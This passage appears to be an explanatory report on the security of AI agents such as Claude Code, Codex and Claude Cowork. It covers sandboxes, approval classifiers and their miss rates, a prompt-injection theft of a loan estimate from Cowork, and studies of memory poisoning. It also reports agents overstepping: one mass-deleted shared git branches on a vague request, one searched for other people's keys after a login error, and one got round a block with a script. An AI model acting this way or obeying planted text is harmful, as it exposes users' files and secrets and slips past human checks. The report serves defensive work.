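- If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may request to run it outside. The request goes through the normal permission process, and a setting can disable this escape route.
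- If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. An organisation that depends on the sandbox has to change this setting.

Data can also leak through an approved domain. Anthropic warns about approving broad domains such as `github.com`, where anyone can have an account. The proxy checks the destination's name but does not inspect the contents of encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a routine upload from one containing a stolen file.

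A sandbox also doesn't protect the project itself, because a coding agent has to be able to change the project's files. But Codex keeps the folder with the project's version history read-only, so a destructive command in the sandbox can damage the current files but not the saved versions. This also means Codex needs approval to save a new version, since that writes to the same folder.

### How the classifier decides

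Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a file that Claude opens during an ordinary task. The file contains an instruction to send `.env`, which holds passwords and keys, to a web address "for validation". Before the text reaches Claude, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans it and may add a warning that the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

If Claude follows the instruction anyway, it requests a command that sends the passwords out. The harness holds the command while the classifier examines it. In the version Anthropic describes, the classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's attempted actions, but not the file or Claude's explanations, so neither the attacker's text nor Claude's arguments can influence it directly. Nothing in the user's messages called for sending passwords to a stranger, so the classifier should block the command.

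The first stage of the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action and can overrule the block. If the block stands, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. The permission prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The error rates below come from Anthropic's own tests, except the last, which comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that worked with Anthropic.

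| Error | Rate | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a harmless action | 0.4% | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees |
| Misses a real action that went beyond the request | 17% | 52 cases from employees' sessions |
| Misses an attempt to send data out | 5.7% | 1,000 synthetic cases |
| Misses a dangerous command in the tester experiment | 11% | 1,053 commands |
| Misses an attack inserted into a coding session | 7%, down from 12% before improvements | Number not published |

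The 17 percent miss rate matters most for everyday use because it concerns real cases in which Claude tried to help and went too far. It is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The first stage alone missed only 6.6 percent, but it also blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, around 850 of the 10,000. The second stage reduced that to about 40 but let more dangerous actions through.

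Codex offers a similar system called Auto-review, although it sends approval requests to the user by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer only considers requests to go beyond the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the 7 refused actions, so only 3 of the 10,000 stopped for a person.

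OpenAI's reviewer also sees relevant tool results and Codex's visible messages. If Codex tries to cancel "job 123", the reviewer can check whether the number came from a list of the user's jobs, while Anthropic's classifier can't tell whether Claude looked it up or made it up. But showing the reviewer more text gives an attacker more ways to influence it, and OpenAI's testers found cases where they could mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

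OpenAI reports that Auto-review caught 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which Codex went too far. That looks better than Anthropic's 83 percent, but Anthropic used real cases, which may well be harder, and neither company ran the other's test. In prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, every attack on Claude in auto mode failed, while 5.83 percent of attacks on Codex with Auto-review succeeded. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Only 0.09 percent of attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without auto mode, so most of the difference in results came from the models, and the tests show little about auto mode itself.

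A user can also give the classifier limits in conversation, such as "don't push", which tells Claude not to upload changes. The classifier then blocks actions that would break the limit, but it has to find the limit in the conversation each time. Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. A deny rule is the better choice for a limit that must hold.

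### "Clean up old branches"

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which agents misbehaved. In one case, an engineer asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch in git, a version-control system, is a separate line of work on a project. Branches can exist on the engineer's own machine and on a server shared with colleagues.

The agent treated the request as permission to clean up the server. It listed the branches there, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete every branch that matched. The engineer may have meant only the local copies. No one had attacked the agent, and no command had failed with an error that might have made it reconsider.

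Anthropic doesn't report how many branches were lost or whether anyone restored them. A colleague who still has a copy of a deleted branch can usually restore it, because deleting a branch from the server doesn't affect other people's machines. Work that existed only on the server is much harder to get back, and files that nobody put under version control may have no copy anywhere.

Auto mode is partly a response to such cases. Under its instructions, the request is too vague to authorise a mass deletion, so the classifier should block the command. To get past the block, the user has to name both the action and the particular thing that makes it dangerous, so saying "You can delete branches" is not enough.

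But this is also the kind of judgement the classifier gets wrong. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but treated a remark from the user as consent when the remark didn't cover the action. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated that as consent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt. Codex's default would have handled the branch case differently, because deleting something on a server needs network access, which requires the user's permission.

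Anthropic has since added more specific checks. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. In September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier also decided whether to allow commands that would delete the home folder, the project folder or the whole disk. By November, Claude Code asked the user instead and refused the command if nobody answered within two minutes. Such commands are rare and serious enough that a person should decide.

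Some of these commands look harmless. Suppose a script runs `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` to empty the folder named in the variable `DIR`. If an earlier step failed and left `DIR` blank, the target becomes `/*`, which means everything on the disk. A tired user who sees the command in a prompt would probably assume it affects only the folder. Anthropic treats this pattern as a threat to the whole disk and recommends writing `"${DIR:?}"/*`, which stops with an error if the variable is blank. It also says its check can miss some commands, so backups are still worth having.

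### Passwords and keys in project files

Programs need passwords and keys to connect to databases, payment services and cloud storage. Developers often keep them in a file called `.env` in the project folder, next to the code. SSH keys, which let a developer log in to other machines, usually sit in the home folder. The operating system treats all of these as ordinary text files.

Most of the controls described above do little to protect passwords and keys. Permission prompts mainly cover changes, but stealing a password requires only reading it. Claude Code's sandbox allows reads almost everywhere by default. The damage also extends beyond the machine, because anyone with the key to a company's database can delete the database from anywhere. Once an agent has read a key, the key may remain in the plain-text transcript after the session ends.

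Auto mode lets Claude read `.env` and send a credential to the service it belongs to, which is often necessary to test a program. It blocks Claude from sending secrets elsewhere, searching for credentials it has not been authorised to use, and printing a working key into the transcript. These blocks address a risk recorded in Anthropic's incident log, where an agent that met a login error began searching settings and files for other keys that might work, though these could have belonged to different tasks.

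An attacker can get around a classifier that relies on what the user wanted by getting the user to submit the malicious instruction. In February 2026, in an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt's routine setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic points out that the classifier had nothing suspicious to catch because the instruction came from the employee. Blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach would have stopped the transfer regardless of who gave the instruction.

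The sandbox in Claude Science, Anthropic's research application for scientists, hides certain credential files and folders, including `.env` files and SSH keys. This protection appears to have developed gradually. In its release notes for 5 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) said an update would remove old entries for these files from the application's records without changing the files themselves.

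Claude Science can also store a user's credentials. Before September 2026, these were available whenever Claude ran code. Now Claude's code receives a credential only after Claude requests it and the user approves. An approval prompt makes more sense here than for routine commands, because it should appear rarely and a scientist can decide whether an analysis may use a particular account.

OpenAI does something similar in the cloud version of Codex. Stored secrets are available while Codex prepares the environment, for instance to download components, but it removes them before the agent starts work.

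Claude Code users can set up stronger protection themselves, but it's easy to leave a gap. Anthropic's example settings block sandboxed commands from reading the home folder but allow the project folder, which protects the SSH keys but leaves `.env` readable. The user also needs a rule against reading `.env`, with the sandbox on so that the rule covers programs started from the shell as well as Claude's file-reading tool. Otherwise a short Python script could read the file, much as Gemini got around the block in Google's Antigravity.

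### Files that shape the next session

Claude Code loads an instruction file called `CLAUDE.md` at the start of each session. A developer uses it to explain how to run the tests, which folders to leave alone or how the team names things. Without it, they would have to repeat these instructions in each new session.

Anyone who can write to `CLAUDE.md` can influence later sessions, as with memory files. Suppose a web page contains an instruction for AI assistants to add the line "upload the test results to this address after each run" to the project's instructions, and Claude complies. Even if the user never visits the page again, a new session the next week loads the line along with the team's real instructions. If the project is shared, colleagues' agents may load it too. Anthropic expects this kind of attack to become a bigger problem as agents keep more information between sessions.

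The classifier may not help much. In auto mode, Claude can edit ordinary project files without review, and Anthropic's list of protected files doesn't include `CLAUDE.md`. The list does cover the `.claude` folder, where Claude Code keeps project settings, but it exempts Claude's own notes, which would be of little use if every entry needed approval. In current versions, the classifier also reads `CLAUDE.md` to help it understand the project when judging an action. A planted line could therefore reach the classifier as well as the agent, even though the classifier isn't shown the web page the line came from.

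A developer can reduce the risk by putting `CLAUDE.md` under version control and checking changes to it before saving them. A sentence that nobody remembers writing is fairly easy to spot in a short file. For stronger protection, a deny rule can stop Claude's editing tool from changing the file, but the team then has to maintain the file by hand.

Settings files are even more dangerous, because they can contain commands that run automatically. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, an attacker could put a command in a project's settings file. When a developer downloaded the project and opened it in Claude Code, the command would run before the developer saw the question "Do you trust this folder?" Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer.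 A project's settings also can't switch a session to auto mode or turn off permission checks.

The same reasoning applies to files that have nothing to do with AI. Many computers run a file called `.bashrc` or `.zshrc` whenever the user opens a terminal. If a sandboxed agent could add a command to that file, the command would later run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Claude Code therefore protects these files.

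In October 2026, Anthropic extended the protection in Claude Science to the folders where several other coding tools, including Codex, keep their settings, so one company's agent can't leave instructions for another's. On Linux, however, the protected folders look empty from inside the sandbox, so if Claude commits all changes from there, git records their files as deleted.

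## Claude Cowork and the files of office workers

Anthropic found that customers were using Claude Code for much more than programming, and on 12 January 2026 it released Claude Cowork, an agent for people who don't write code. The user chooses a folder, and Claude can read, edit and create files in it. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) suggests using the agent to sort and rename the files in a cluttered downloads folder, or to make a list of expenses from screenshots.

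Cowork began as a research preview, an early release for testing. It ran only on Macs and cost at least $100 a month, as Willison noted in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (2026). By the end of January, Anthropic had extended it to a cheaper personal plan and to its Team and Enterprise plans for organisations. A Windows version followed in February and the general release in April.

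### A computer inside the computer

Claude Code's permission prompts don't help much if the user can't read commands. Anthropic gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in a folder and its subfolders. Few office workers could tell whether that is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement.

Cowork's first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs as a program on the real one. The virtual machine could access only two folders on the disk: the one the user had chosen and `.claude`, a settings folder. Passwords stayed in the real computer's password store. If a recruiter shared a folder of job applications and Claude ran a script that deleted every file it could find, the recruiter would lose the applications but not the tax returns in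 another folder.

This was stricter than Claude Code's sandbox, which a command can leave with permission. In Cowork's original design, no program could grant such an exception.

Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer. Before the change, Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help find the fault. Commands and code still run in the virtual machine, and Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal.

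That seems right for code, but less clearly so for files. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent loop now reads and writes files directly on the computer, and the app's own permission check restricts it to the connected folders. Such checks can contain mistakes, like the missing slash in the memory tool. Anthropic warns of one such mistake, in which the software checks a path before following links, so a link inside an approved folder can lead to a file outside it.

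The virtual machine can't protect the files the user has shared, because Claude needs them for the job. These may well be the most valuable files on an office worker's computer. Cowork can limit the damage by opening a folder as read-only, or by allowing changes but not deletions. It also asks before permanently deleting a file.

In March 2026, Anthropic added computer use, which lets Claude click and type on the user's screen. The folder limits and the deletion prompt don't apply to this feature. Claude asks for permission to use each app, but through an approved app it can open, change or delete files outside the shared folders. When Cowork launched, Anthropic promised that Claude couldn't read or edit anything unless the user explicitly gave it access. A user can now give that access by approving an app, without realising how many files the app can open.

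### How a loan estimate left the sandbox

Two days after the launch, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrates how an attacker could steal files from a folder shared with Cowork. In the demonstration, the user connects a folder of confidential property documents. The user then uploads a file that seems to contain instructions for analysing real estate, of the sort people share online, and asks Cowork to apply them to the folder.

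The uploaded file also contained a prompt injection in text that a human reader wouldn't notice. The injection contained instructions for Claude to upload one of the user's documents to Anthropic's file storage, under the attacker's account. Claude uploaded a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers, and the attacker could then ask Claude questions about it. Cowork never asked the user for approval.

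The virtual machine blocked nearly all outgoing connections but allowed those to Anthropic, which Cowork needs to work. The filter checked where data was going but not whose account would receive it. All three of Willison's conditions for data theft were therefore present, since data could leave through Anthropic's own service.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. In a separate test with a user who was developing an AI tool, it got the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records by the same route. PromptArmor doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the tests show that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed. The firm sells monitoring for such risks, so it has an interest in alarming results. But Anthropic later confirmed the route, which makes the basic finding hard to doubt.

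### A known weakness

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness to Anthropic before Cowork existed. PromptArmor says he found it in Claude's ordinary chat product, while Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) says he found it in Claude Code in October 2025. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged the problem but didn't fix it.

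If PromptArmor is right about the product, Cowork made the weakness much more serious. In the chat product, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers and has no access to the user's disk, so an attacker could take only what was in the conversation or reachable from it. In Cowork, the same attack could reach whole folders on the user's computer.

In response to the demonstration, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and promised to update the virtual machine, as TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported in January. The eventual fix was a second filter inside the virtual machine. It allows requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's own temporary credential, so uploads to someone else's account fail.

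Anthropic didn't publish the date of the fix. It described the change in an article that Willison (2026) linked to on 30 May, so the route may have stayed open for a few days to more than four months after the demonstration. Neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic mentions a real victim. Anthropic describes the incident as a risk it had missed, which is too favourable to the company if Rehberger had already reported it.

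Anthropic had treated its list of approved addresses as a list of safe destinations. The article draws the useful lesson that approving an address also allows everything a program can do there. As with GitHub and Claude Code's sandbox, this includes uploads to a stranger's account, and the fix for Anthropic's own address does not cover other sites. Cowork's network limits also do not cover web searches, Claude's browser extension or connectors, which link Claude to services such as email.

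### What an office worker could have noticed

At launch, Anthropic advised Cowork users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program. PromptArmor agreed, and its demonstration is a good test of the advice.

The document looked ordinary to the user, and Claude opened it and the property files as asked. The first sign of trouble was a line in Cowork showing that a command was running. The user had to expand that line to see the technical request, and even then the address in it belonged to Anthropic. A user who understood the request and stopped the task might still have been too late, because the command was already running and the user could not get the file back afterwards.

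Anthropic's advice has since become more realistic. As of late November 2026, its *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users not to expect to check every command, but to look for patterns, such as Claude opening files or websites they hadn't mentioned, or doing more than they had asked. Neither sign would have helped much here, because the user had asked Claude to work with the stolen document, and Claude sent it to Anthropic itself. Anthropic also concedes that Claude could act on an injected instruction before the user notices.

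Watching works better against slow, visible mistakes. If a user asks Claude to rename the photos from one trip and it starts renaming photos from another, the user can stop it after a few files. But someone has to be at the computer, and Cowork can run scheduled tasks overnight. Anthropic recommends reviewing the output of these tasks after each run. This might catch a bad summary, but if the summary is correct, reading it wouldn't show that Claude had also sent a file to a stranger.

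Cowork has three approval modes. In "Manually approve", the user approves or rejects each action that needs permission. In "Automatically approve", Claude checks actions for safety before they run, but skips connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow" unless the connector marks them as destructive. In "Skip all approvals", actions run without any check. Anthropic recommends the manual mode for sensitive files. But professional testers in an Anthropic experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and there is little reason to expect an accountant to do better with a command that appears to contact Anthropic.

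The more useful precautions come before the task starts. Anthropic suggests creating a separate folder for Claude and keeping backups. A bookkeeper who needs a summary of four invoices can copy only those invoices into the folder, so an attacker could still steal them but not the payroll files.

Anthropic goes further and advises against sharing sensitive files such as financial documents at all. This is safe, but it rules out a lot of office work and is hard to reconcile with the company's own suggestion to use Cowork for expenses. Anthropic also says that users remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. That is reasonable for the choice of folder, but much harder to defend when text the user couldn't see causes the harm and the data leaves through a connection Anthropic had approved.

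### Records that employers didn't have

An employee's shared folder often contains the company's files or its customers' data, so the employer also has reason to care. To investigate a leak, a company needs a record of what Claude did. Anthropic's *Visibility* distinguishes several kinds of record. Audit logs list events, such as a user signing in or an administrator changing a setting, but contain no conversation text. The Compliance API lets a company's own software fetch data from Anthropic, including the text of conversations and files. A data export is a bulk copy of the organisation's data.

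During the research preview, Cowork activity didn't appear in any of these. In late March, two months after organisations got access, Cowork kept its conversation history on the employee's computer, according to Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026). Anthropic's usual retention rules didn't apply to that history, and administrators couldn't manage or export it.

If a company suspected that a customer list had leaked through a former employee's use of Cowork, its administrator would have had to find the employee's laptop and hope that the history was still on it. Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. But it had turned Cowork on by default for everyone in an organisation, so an administrator who hadn't read the warning had probably left it on.

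Syracuse University disabled Cowork for all its users and considered the missing records the most critical concern (*Claude Cowork*).

Organisations could already receive data on usage, costs and tool activity through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending such data to a monitoring system. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes an expanded version that also reports which files Claude read or changed and whether a person approved each action. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, no data is sent by default, so an administrator has to set this up. Even then, current versions leave out prompts and answers unless the company chooses to include them, and Anthropic says the data doesn't replace audit logs for compliance.

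By August 2026, Anthropic had added Cowork to the Compliance API, saying in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that this "closes a gap". The table compares the arrangements in late March with the newer ones that Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* described in late November.

| Source of information | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
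| Audit logs | No Cowork activity | Anthropic doesn't say |
| Data exports | No Cowork activity | Anthropic doesn't say |
| Compliance API | No Cowork activity | Prompts, answers and tool calls, in beta |
| OpenTelemetry | Usage, costs and tool activity | Also file access and approvals |
| History on the employee's computer | Administrators can't manage or export it | Administrators can't manage or delete it, but can retrieve session content through the Compliance API |
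| Company security software | Can't see inside the virtual machine | Can run inside it, in beta |

The change to security software matters because the virtual machine, which protected the computer from Claude, had also hidden Claude's activity from the programs many companies use to detect attacks. Security teams could tell from these programs that a virtual machine was running, but not what happened inside it.

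Small firms have benefited less because Anthropic offers the Compliance API only to Enterprise customers and developers on its platform. A company on the Team plan still has to rely mainly on OpenTelemetry.

To prevent leaks, enterprise customers can also restrict which folders employees may share with Cowork. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) describes a second safeguard, available since August 2026, which lets customers check each prompt and tool result on their own server before it reaches Claude. The server could block a document containing Social Security numbers, or a hidden instruction, though only if it recognised the instruction.

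### One history on the laptop, another on the server

An advantage of keeping the history on the employee's computer is that Anthropic stores less data. If a recruiter asks Claude about an applicant's sick leave, the conversation isn't kept in a central archive for years. However, Anthropic still receives just as much data.

The disadvantage is that the only full record belongs to the person whose work the company may need to examine. That person might delete it or lose the laptop. Losing the record also hurts an honest employee, since it might have shown that a planted instruction, not the employee, caused a leak.

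The Compliance API lets employers retrieve transcripts of employees' local sessions. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that Anthropic records each request from a local session as it arrives. This requires no extra software on the employee's computer and collects no additional text, but it means the text is kept much longer. Anthropic keeps the transcripts for six years by default, or for a period of at least 30 days chosen by the organisation. It doesn't mask passwords or personal data in them.

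The history on the laptop also remains, and the administrator still can't delete it remotely. A company's 30-day limit therefore deletes the transcript on Anthropic's servers, but the employee's copy may last much longer.

A transcript would have helped to investigate an attack like PromptArmor's, because it would have included Claude's upload request and probably the hidden instruction. However, Anthropic cuts long entries to 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more. The transcript also contains only what Claude received and produced. If Claude runs a script that quietly changes fifty files, the reviewer sees the script and its output but no independent record of the changes. The reviewer also has to know what to look for. Anthropic warns that after a successful injection, a log may show only an authorised request.

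Companies have to decide in advance whether to turn on the Compliance API and how long to keep transcripts. Anthropic captures local sessions only while the API is on, and nobody can recover the missing ones later. Extending the retention period doesn't bring back deleted transcripts. Keeping transcripts for six years seems excessive for routine office work unless the law requires it. A company could set a shorter period and copy the sessions it needs for an investigation into its own archive, as a fictional company does in Anthropic's training material.

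For many users, the local history is disappearing anyway. Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on personal plans have run on Anthropic's servers, and only tasks that users started on their computers before then still run locally. Cloud sessions are on by default for Team plans and off by default for Enterprise plans. In a cloud session, Claude's code runs outside the user's computer and can't reach the company's network, and tasks can continue while the laptop is closed.

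Anthropic saves Cowork's cloud sessions and their files to the user's account. If Claude needs a document from the laptop during a cloud session, the desktop app fetches it from a connected folder and Claude processes it on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic has no default retention period for cloud sessions. Enterprise administrators can retrieve the transcripts, but the security software that can now run inside the local virtual machine doesn't cover cloud sessions.

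## Experiments with notes planted in an agent's memory

The theft from Cowork happened within a single session. Memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in an agent's notes, can take effect weeks later. In 2026, several research groups measured how often it works.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack on an email assistant. The attacker sends a message claiming that a colleague of the user has a new email address, and the assistant saves the address in its memory. In a later session, when the message is no longer in the context window, the user asks the assistant to write to the colleague. The memory software retrieves the saved address, and the assistant sends the email to the attacker.

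By then, little looks suspicious, because the user has made an ordinary request and the assistant has looked up an address in its own notes.

The attack fails if the agent does not save the claim, the software does not retrieve it, or the agent ignores it. Some reported success rates count only how often the agent saved the claim, so it is important to check what each rate measures.

An ordinary prompt injection works only while its text is in the context window, but an entry planted in memory persists across sessions, so it can eventually succeed even if its chance in any one session is low. Suppose the software retrieves a planted entry in 5 percent of sessions, independently each time. The chance that the entry appears at least once in 30 sessions is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79 percent. If the agent acts on the entry in a quarter of the sessions where it appears, the chance that it does so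 at least once in 30 sessions is about 31 percent.

A model may also trust a saved entry more than the email it came from. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness inserts memories into the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places at the start of the context. Models trust the system prompt more than tool results, and defences that examine tool results don't examine the system prompt.

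### Early attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini

Researchers first demonstrated memory poisoning on products already in use. Johann Rehberger, who also reported the weakness behind the Cowork theft, demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT's memory in 2024 and one on Google's Gemini in 2025.

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory. The agent can use websites and carry out tasks for the user. An agent without memory can still obey an instruction on a web page, but the instruction can't carry over to later sessions. The drawback is that users have to explain their preferences again each session.

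According to Das and colleagues, the early demonstrations mostly attracted brief attention before the companies fixed the flaws. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds or whether it would work on a memory with a different design. The 2026 studies tried to measure both.

### How planted text gets into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which an agent comes to save something:

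- It follows an explicit instruction to remember.
- It follows a standing instruction from the developer, such as "save relevant information", and decides for itself what is relevant.
- It summarises a long conversation when the context window fills up or the session ends.
- It turns a task it has just completed into a procedure for next time.

An attacker can exploit each of the ways an agent saves notes. A web page can tell the agent to remember a false preference, state a false fact that seems worth saving, or repeat a claim so often that the agent's summary includes it. If a task contains a harmful step, the agent may save that step as part of the procedure.

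The researchers built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 test attacks of six kinds, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. Both used GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download. After each attack, a second model checked whether the agent had saved the planted text. If it had, the researchers started a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent acted on the entry. The table shows how often the whole attack worked, calculated by multiplying the success rates of these two steps.

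| What the attacker does | OpenClaw saves it | OpenClaw saves it and acts on it | HERMES saves it | HERMES saves it and acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| Tells it to save something once the user gives a common reply such as "yes" | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| Repeats a claim so that a summary keeps it | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| Presents a false fact as ordinary information | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
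| Describes an invented success with a past task | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| Gets the agent to save a harmful procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 36% |

The two agents ran on the same model, so the gap comes from the software around it. HERMES saves information more freely and starts condensing its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved notes at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads an old entry only if it searches for one. OpenClaw saved the "yes" attack in 68 percent of cases but acted on only about one in seven of those entries.

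Agents save and load notes freely because this helps them with long jobs. MPBench doesn't measure how much of this help OpenClaw gives up, so its results aren't enough to conclude that developers should copy OpenClaw.

The rates for email, Slack and web pages are also less certain, because the researchers pasted the planted text into the prompt instead of having the agent fetch it. They labeled the text as untrusted data from outside, which might have made the agent more careful than it would be in practice. On the other hand, pasting the text into the prompt ensured that the agent saw it.

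### What happens in later sessions

MPBench tests only one later request. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through 155 series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, some of them 60 sessions long. The attacker controlled one tool result, usually in the first session, and did nothing after that. The researchers compared five memory systems, mainly with GPT-5.6-Luna.

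Four of the systems saved the planted text in at least 97 percent of runs. The exception, Mem0, saved it in 61 percent. Mem0 extracts separate facts from each session and discards the rest.

Retrieval varied much more. When all the tasks in a series came from the same field, a system called A-MEM retrieved planted text in 90 percent of later tasks, and one called Graphiti did so in 33 percent. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word, but its search returns only short facts about how things are related, and those facts did not include the text.

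Agents acted on the planted text in 8 to 21 percent of later tasks, depending on the memory system, and at least once in 15 to 46 percent of runs. When another model repeatedly rewrote the text to suit each memory system, agents acted on it at least once in 30 to 71 percent of runs.

Torres and colleagues report a much higher figure. They sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to assistants with five memory designs and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On average, the assistants saved the planted text in 98 percent of cases and acted on it in about 60 percent. But each of the 16 scenarios ended with a request the attacker had anticipated, such as emailing a colleague whose address had supposedly changed. MemoryDojo used ordinary tasks, many of which gave the agent little reason to use the planted text. The 60 percent is therefore a better estimate of the risk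 when a user makes the request the attacker anticipated, while MemoryDojo's 8 to 21 percent is a better estimate of the risk in an average later task.

A memory that already holds many other entries offers some protection against planted text. In another part of MemoryDojo, each agent began with a history of about 50 harmless conversations, and agents acted on planted text in at most about 5 percent of later tasks. Agents using the memory system Letta never acted on it, but those using Memora still did so at least once in 45 percent of runs.

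Planted text can also spread when an agent obeys an entry and saves a record of what it did. A later session can retrieve that record as evidence of how the user likes things done. Even before the researchers tuned the text, 18 to 40 percent of the sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved a later copy, often together with the original. Deleting the original entry may therefore not be enough to remove the planted text from memory.

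### Attacks that wait for a sensitive subject

Das and colleagues studied an attack that takes effect when the user mentions sensitive information. An email assistant reads a message from the attacker and saves an instruction hidden in it. Up to 100 harmless sessions follow. When the user later asks for help with a tax return, for example, and mentions an income and an employer, the assistant emails those details to the attacker.

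After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded in 80 to 100 percent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 to 85 percent with GPT-5-mini, depending on the design of the memory. The number of harmless sessions made no clear difference, perhaps because the planted entry was about the same subject the user eventually raised.

The attacker's access was fairly realistic, since they could only send emails and couldn't access the memory directly. But the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, tools and type of memory. An automated search refined each email for up to 40 rounds by testing it on a copy of the assistant. An attacker could test emails in much the same way on a popular product by signing up for it, but would find this harder with a company's in-house assistant.

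In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) later ran the same benchmark on other models. Without any defence, the attack never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate was 20 percent against GPT-5.4, 25 percent against GLM-5 and 80 percent against Kimi K2.5, in each case with the most vulnerable type of memory.

The choice of model seems to matter a great deal. The zero for Claude is encouraging but not a guarantee, because an email that fools one model may fail on another, and an attacker who prepared emails specifically for Claude might do better.

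### Notes that look harmless when the agent saves them

A developer might try to stop planted notes by checking each entry before the agent saves it. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this defence using 1,227 cases, divided into three groups, and ten models, with GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Flash among the newest.

Some planted notes consist of a single false entry, such as a wrong address for a company's server. Others split the falsehood across several entries. One entry records that the company has two servers, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives the new server's address, which belongs to the attacker. None of these looks alarming, but an agent that retrieves all three will probably use the attacker's server. The rest contain an instruction that applies only in a certain situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report.

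The table shows how often the model then gave the answer the attacker wanted. The consistency check examines each entry as the agent saves it. The combined defence adds a filter for unusual entries and gives less weight to unreliable sources at retrieval.

| Planted text | No defence | Consistency check | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single false entry | 45% | 5% | 4% |
| Several harmless-looking pieces | 52% | 23% | 12% |
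| Dormant instruction | 77% | 28% | 14% |

The consistency check stopped about nine in ten of the single-entry attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only a little over half of those that used several entries. It is still well worth having, since the models' accuracy on harmless tasks barely changed, from 94.4 to 93.7 percent. But it can't assess what an entry will do in combination with others, or in a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

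Filters designed for ordinary prompt injection have a similar weakness, because they look for commands and a message that merely states a false fact doesn't contain one. The best filter that Dash and colleagues tried detected 84 percent of the attacks with recognisable signs of an instruction, but only 43 percent of those without. Retraining filters on examples of memory poisoning helped little. When Torres and colleagues had ChatGPT look for prompt injections in their emails, it flagged 85 percent of the bluntly worded ones and 6 percent of the polite ones.

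None of these studies shows exactly how a commercial assistant would fare. MemoryDojo probably comes closest in the attacker's access and the models tested. Its attacker controls a single tool result, and it includes GPT-5.6-Luna, though its other three models are smaller "mini" or "Flash" versions. The emails and invitations in the study by Torres and colleagues are just as realistic, but one of their models, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and old. MemPoison includes cases where the attacker's text arrives as the user's own input, which an outsider usually can't arrange. The studies mostly tested assistants that the researchers had assembled themselves, so applying their percentages to ChatGPT or Claude would be a mistake.

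### Companies that plant recommendations

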